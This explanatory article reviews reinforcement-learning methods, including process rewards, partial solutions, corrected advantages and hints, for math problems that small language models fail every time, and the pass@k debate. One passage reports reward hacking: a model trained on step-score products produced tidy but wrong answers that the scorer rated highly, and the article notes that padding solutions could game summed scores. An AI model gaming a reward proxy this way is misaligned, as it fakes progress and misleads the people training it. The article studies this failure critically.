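Two solutions may be wrong to different degrees. One may contain a single slip near the end, while the other may misread the question. A *process reward model*, a second network trained to judge whether each step of a solution is sound, can distinguish the two when the final check cannot.

VeriGate uses these step scores only when every attempt at a problem has failed. For each step, it adds up the scores of that step and all later ones. It then normalizes these sums by subtracting their average across the group and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose two failed attempts have step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, 0.2, 0.1. The first attempt's sums are 1.8, 0.9, 0.1, and the second's are 1.2, 0.3, 0.1. The advantages of the second steps are then about 0.27 and −0.69, so the model learns to prefer the better second step even though both answers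 were wrong.

A weakness of the sums is that they include more terms for early steps and long solutions. In the example, both first steps get a positive advantage and both last steps get a negative one. A model might gain by padding its solutions with harmless steps.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang report that average accuracy improved by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model. These figures average the relative gains on six benchmarks, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. The average score rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger. On AIME 2024, the larger model's 50% relative gain means it solved three of the 30 problems instead of two.

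The share of problems that earned no reward fell faster than under GRPO. But on a subset that still earned no reward after a pass of ordinary training, correct answers remained rare with every method the researchers used.

Step scores are another proxy, and they can fail badly. When the researchers used the product of the step scores as the reward instead of the final check, the scores rose quickly but correctness hardly changed. After this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% after GRPO. Its answers had a tidy, step-by-step format that the process reward model scored highly, but they often contained basic errors. Using the scores only on failed groups limits the damage, but the scores are least reliable on the problems that produce those groups. They matched correctness fairly well on MATH problems and much less well on DAPO-MATH.

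### Revealing part of a solution

Many training sets include a worked solution to each problem. The model succeeds more often if it sees the opening of the solution and only has to finish the rest, so the length of the opening controls the difficulty. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts this length every ten steps to keep the success rate over recent attempts near 50%, where groups are most informative. Harder problems get somewhat longer openings. In roughly the last fifth of training, the openings shrink to nothing so that the model practises solving whole problems.

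He trained models on about 6,800 of the harder DeepMath problems and tested them without help on 1,000 others. Both methods in the table used the same amount of training compute, not counting a preliminary measurement of each problem's difficulty.

| Model | Correct after GRPO | Correct after training with partial solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.6% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.1% | 48.2% |
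| Qwen3-4B | 54.9% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 51.7% | 59.9% |

Simpler remedies helped the 1.7-billion-parameter model much less. Accuracy was 31.7% with 16 attempts per problem instead of eight, 30.8% when training left out the problems the model never solved, and 33.1% when the model first learned to imitate the worked solutions. With partial solutions of fixed length, accuracy was 36.2%.

Beliaev also examined the problems that this model had failed in all 16 attempts before training. After training, its average success rate on them was about 17% for a single unaided attempt, and it solved about 22% of them at least once in 16 attempts. Because the two figures are close, the model must have been fairly reliable on most of the problems it had learned to solve. Bad luck in the original 16 attempts cannot explain much of this improvement.

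Some of the improvement may be recall, because the model had seen large parts of the solutions to these problems during training and the check rewarded it for reaching their particular answers. The results on new problems are better evidence of skill, but they are surprisingly large for such a simple change and come from one independent researcher who has not released his code or detailed training data. Another team should reproduce them before anyone relies on the exact figures.

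In principle, this method can help even if a model's unaided chance of success is zero. A model that could never solve a problem from the start may be able to finish it from the halfway point, and the skills it practises there may later help with the first half. But the model must still be able to do the part that remains. On one set of hard MATH problems, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues found that even providing the complete worked solution raised the success rate only to 79%.

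### Credit for solutions that needed help

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues call information that is available only during training *privileged*. They object that a model trained with it learns to solve the easier version of each problem, while its users will give it the harder one. Their method, OC-GRPO, corrects for this by multiplying each part of the update by the ratio

probability of the answer without help / probability of the answer with help.

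An answer the model might well have written unaided keeps its full credit, while one that mostly copies the revealed solution gets very little. If the success rate is p without help and q with it, the ratio of an answer's probability without help to its probability with help averages p/q over correct answers and (1 − p)/(1 − q) over wrong ones. With p = 0.1% and q = 50%, correct answers keep 0.2% of their credit on average, while wrong answers count about double.

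This correction brings back part of the original problem. On average, the corrected update equals the one that unaided training would produce with unlimited attempts. If every unaided attempt would fail, that update is zero, so the exact correction cancels the benefit of the help. The version used in practice computes a separate ratio for each word or piece of a word and does not multiply them together, so correct answers keep more credit than the exact correction would give them.

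The results show the same tension. The table gives the average share of single unaided attempts that were correct. POPE is an earlier method that reveals part of the solution but lacks the correction, and its results come from the researchers' own implementation of it.

| Training | 7 billion: hard training problems | 7 billion: other benchmarks | 3 billion: hard training problems | 3 billion: other benchmarks |
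|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 26.8% | 0.3% | 22.0% |
| GRPO | 1.0% | 27.8% | 1.0% | 23.5% |
| POPE | 6.8% | 30.3% | 6.1% | 24.0% |
| OC-GRPO | 6.2% | 31.7% | 1.3% | 25.2% |

OC-GRPO had the best average on the other benchmarks at both model sizes. But with the 3-billion-parameter model, it was barely better than GRPO on the hard training problems, where POPE did far better. A developer who compared only benchmark averages would choose OC-GRPO and might not notice how little it helped on the hard problems. The 3-billion results come from a single training run, and POPE's lead on the training problems could be partly due to recall, so it is unclear which method teaches the model more. Even the 7-billion-parameter model trained with OC-GRPO failed all 16 attempts on about 85% of the hard training problems.

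Xia and colleagues use written hints instead of partial solutions. When a language model fails every attempt at a problem, a second model reads one of the failed attempts and the stored solution, then writes several short hints. The first model tries again with each hint, and training uses the best hint. "Try factoring the left-hand side" is a better hint than the factorisation because the model might have tried factoring on its own.

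They measure a hint's *reliance* as the average, over the correct answers it produces, of the logarithm of the answer's probability with the hint divided by its probability without it. If p_h is the success rate with the hint and ρ is the reliance, they prove that

p ≥ p_h × exp(−ρ).

If half of the hinted attempts succeed and ρ is 2.3, the unaided success rate is at least 5%. The second model receives a higher reward for hints that produce mixed groups and have low reliance.

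The inequality describes the model's current abilities, not how much it will learn from a hint. It also implies that any effective hint for a very hard problem has high reliance. For example, if p = 0.1% and p_h = 50%, ρ is at least ln 500, or about 6.2. A preference for low reliance therefore favours problems the model can almost solve. The working version weakens this preference by dividing the reliance by the length of the answer. Xia and colleagues report that their method beat GRPO and earlier hint methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

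### Does training widen what a model can solve?

*Does reinforcement learning really incentivize reasoning capacity in LLMs beyond the base model?* (Yue et al., 2025) started a dispute over whether training with verifiable rewards lets a model solve new problems or mainly makes it better at finding answers it could already produce.

The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose an untrained model has a 50% chance per attempt on half of the problems and 2% on the other half. Training raises the 50% to 95% and lowers the 2% to 0.2%.

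| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 48% | 70% |

The trained model looks much better to a user who asks once. But its chance of solving a hard problem on any given attempt has fallen to a tenth of what it was, and this drop is visible only over many attempts.

Yu and colleagues found a reversal of this kind when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Its accuracy in one attempt improved greatly, but with 256 attempts it solved fewer problems on AMC23 and MATH than the base model did. A loss of variety in its answers may be part of the cause. Multiplying the advantages of correct answers by ten made the model's answers much less varied and worsened its results over many attempts. When they instead divided those advantages by ten, the model kept up with the base model at 256 attempts, although training sometimes became unstable.

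Results from guided training are more favourable, but they stop at 16 attempts.

| Pass@16 | Untrained | GRPO | Guided training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliaev, Qwen3-1.7B | 32.8% | 35.1% | 56.3% |
| Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 7 billion | 49.0% | 49.6% | 51.4% |
| Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 3 billion | 45.9% | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 39.0% | 38.5% |

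Plain GRPO added little at 16 attempts in any of these tests. OC-GRPO improved single-attempt results at all three model sizes, but it improved pass@16 over GRPO only for the largest model. It seems to have made the two smaller models more likely to answer correctly without helping them solve more problems in 16 attempts. Beliaev's large gain suggests that training can expand the set of problems a model can solve, but it does not refute the critics of ordinary training, because his model also received information from worked solutions that it might never have found by itself. The untrained model might also catch up with more attempts.

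Pass@k can also overstate an untrained model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. The usual check covers only the final answer, so it would count that problem as solved. To judge how much a model can do, researchers would also have to examine the reasoning behind its rare correct answers.

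The evidence so far supports a limited version of the sceptical view. GRPO without outside help mostly improves the odds on problems that a model can already solve sometimes, and it can make rare solutions rarer. Better odds still help someone who asks once and cannot check the answer. Losing rare solutions matters more to someone who can check hundreds of attempts automatically, for example when searching for a formal proof.

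### Evidence from small open models

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen family, and nearly all concerned mathematics. In Beliaev's tests, the gain from partial solutions shrank from 22 percentage points at 0.6 billion parameters to nine at 4 billion. Larger models may benefit less from partial solutions in general. Or the same problems may just be easier for them, in which case the gain might return on problems hard enough that the larger models also fail.

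The leading laboratories have published little about how they handle these problems. DeepSeek has described its use of GRPO. The developers of Kimi k1.5 reported in 2025 that they chose training problems more often when the model's success rate was low, a method that Heckel and colleagues also discuss. Yu and colleagues name OpenAI's o1 as a GRPO system too, but OpenAI has not published the algorithm it used. A company with enough computing power could have its model attempt each hard problem hundreds of times, write hints for the problem, or leave it out, and outsiders could not tell from a higher average benchmark score which it had done. They would need to know how many training problems the model never earned a reward on, before and after training, and how its success over many attempts changed at each level of difficulty.
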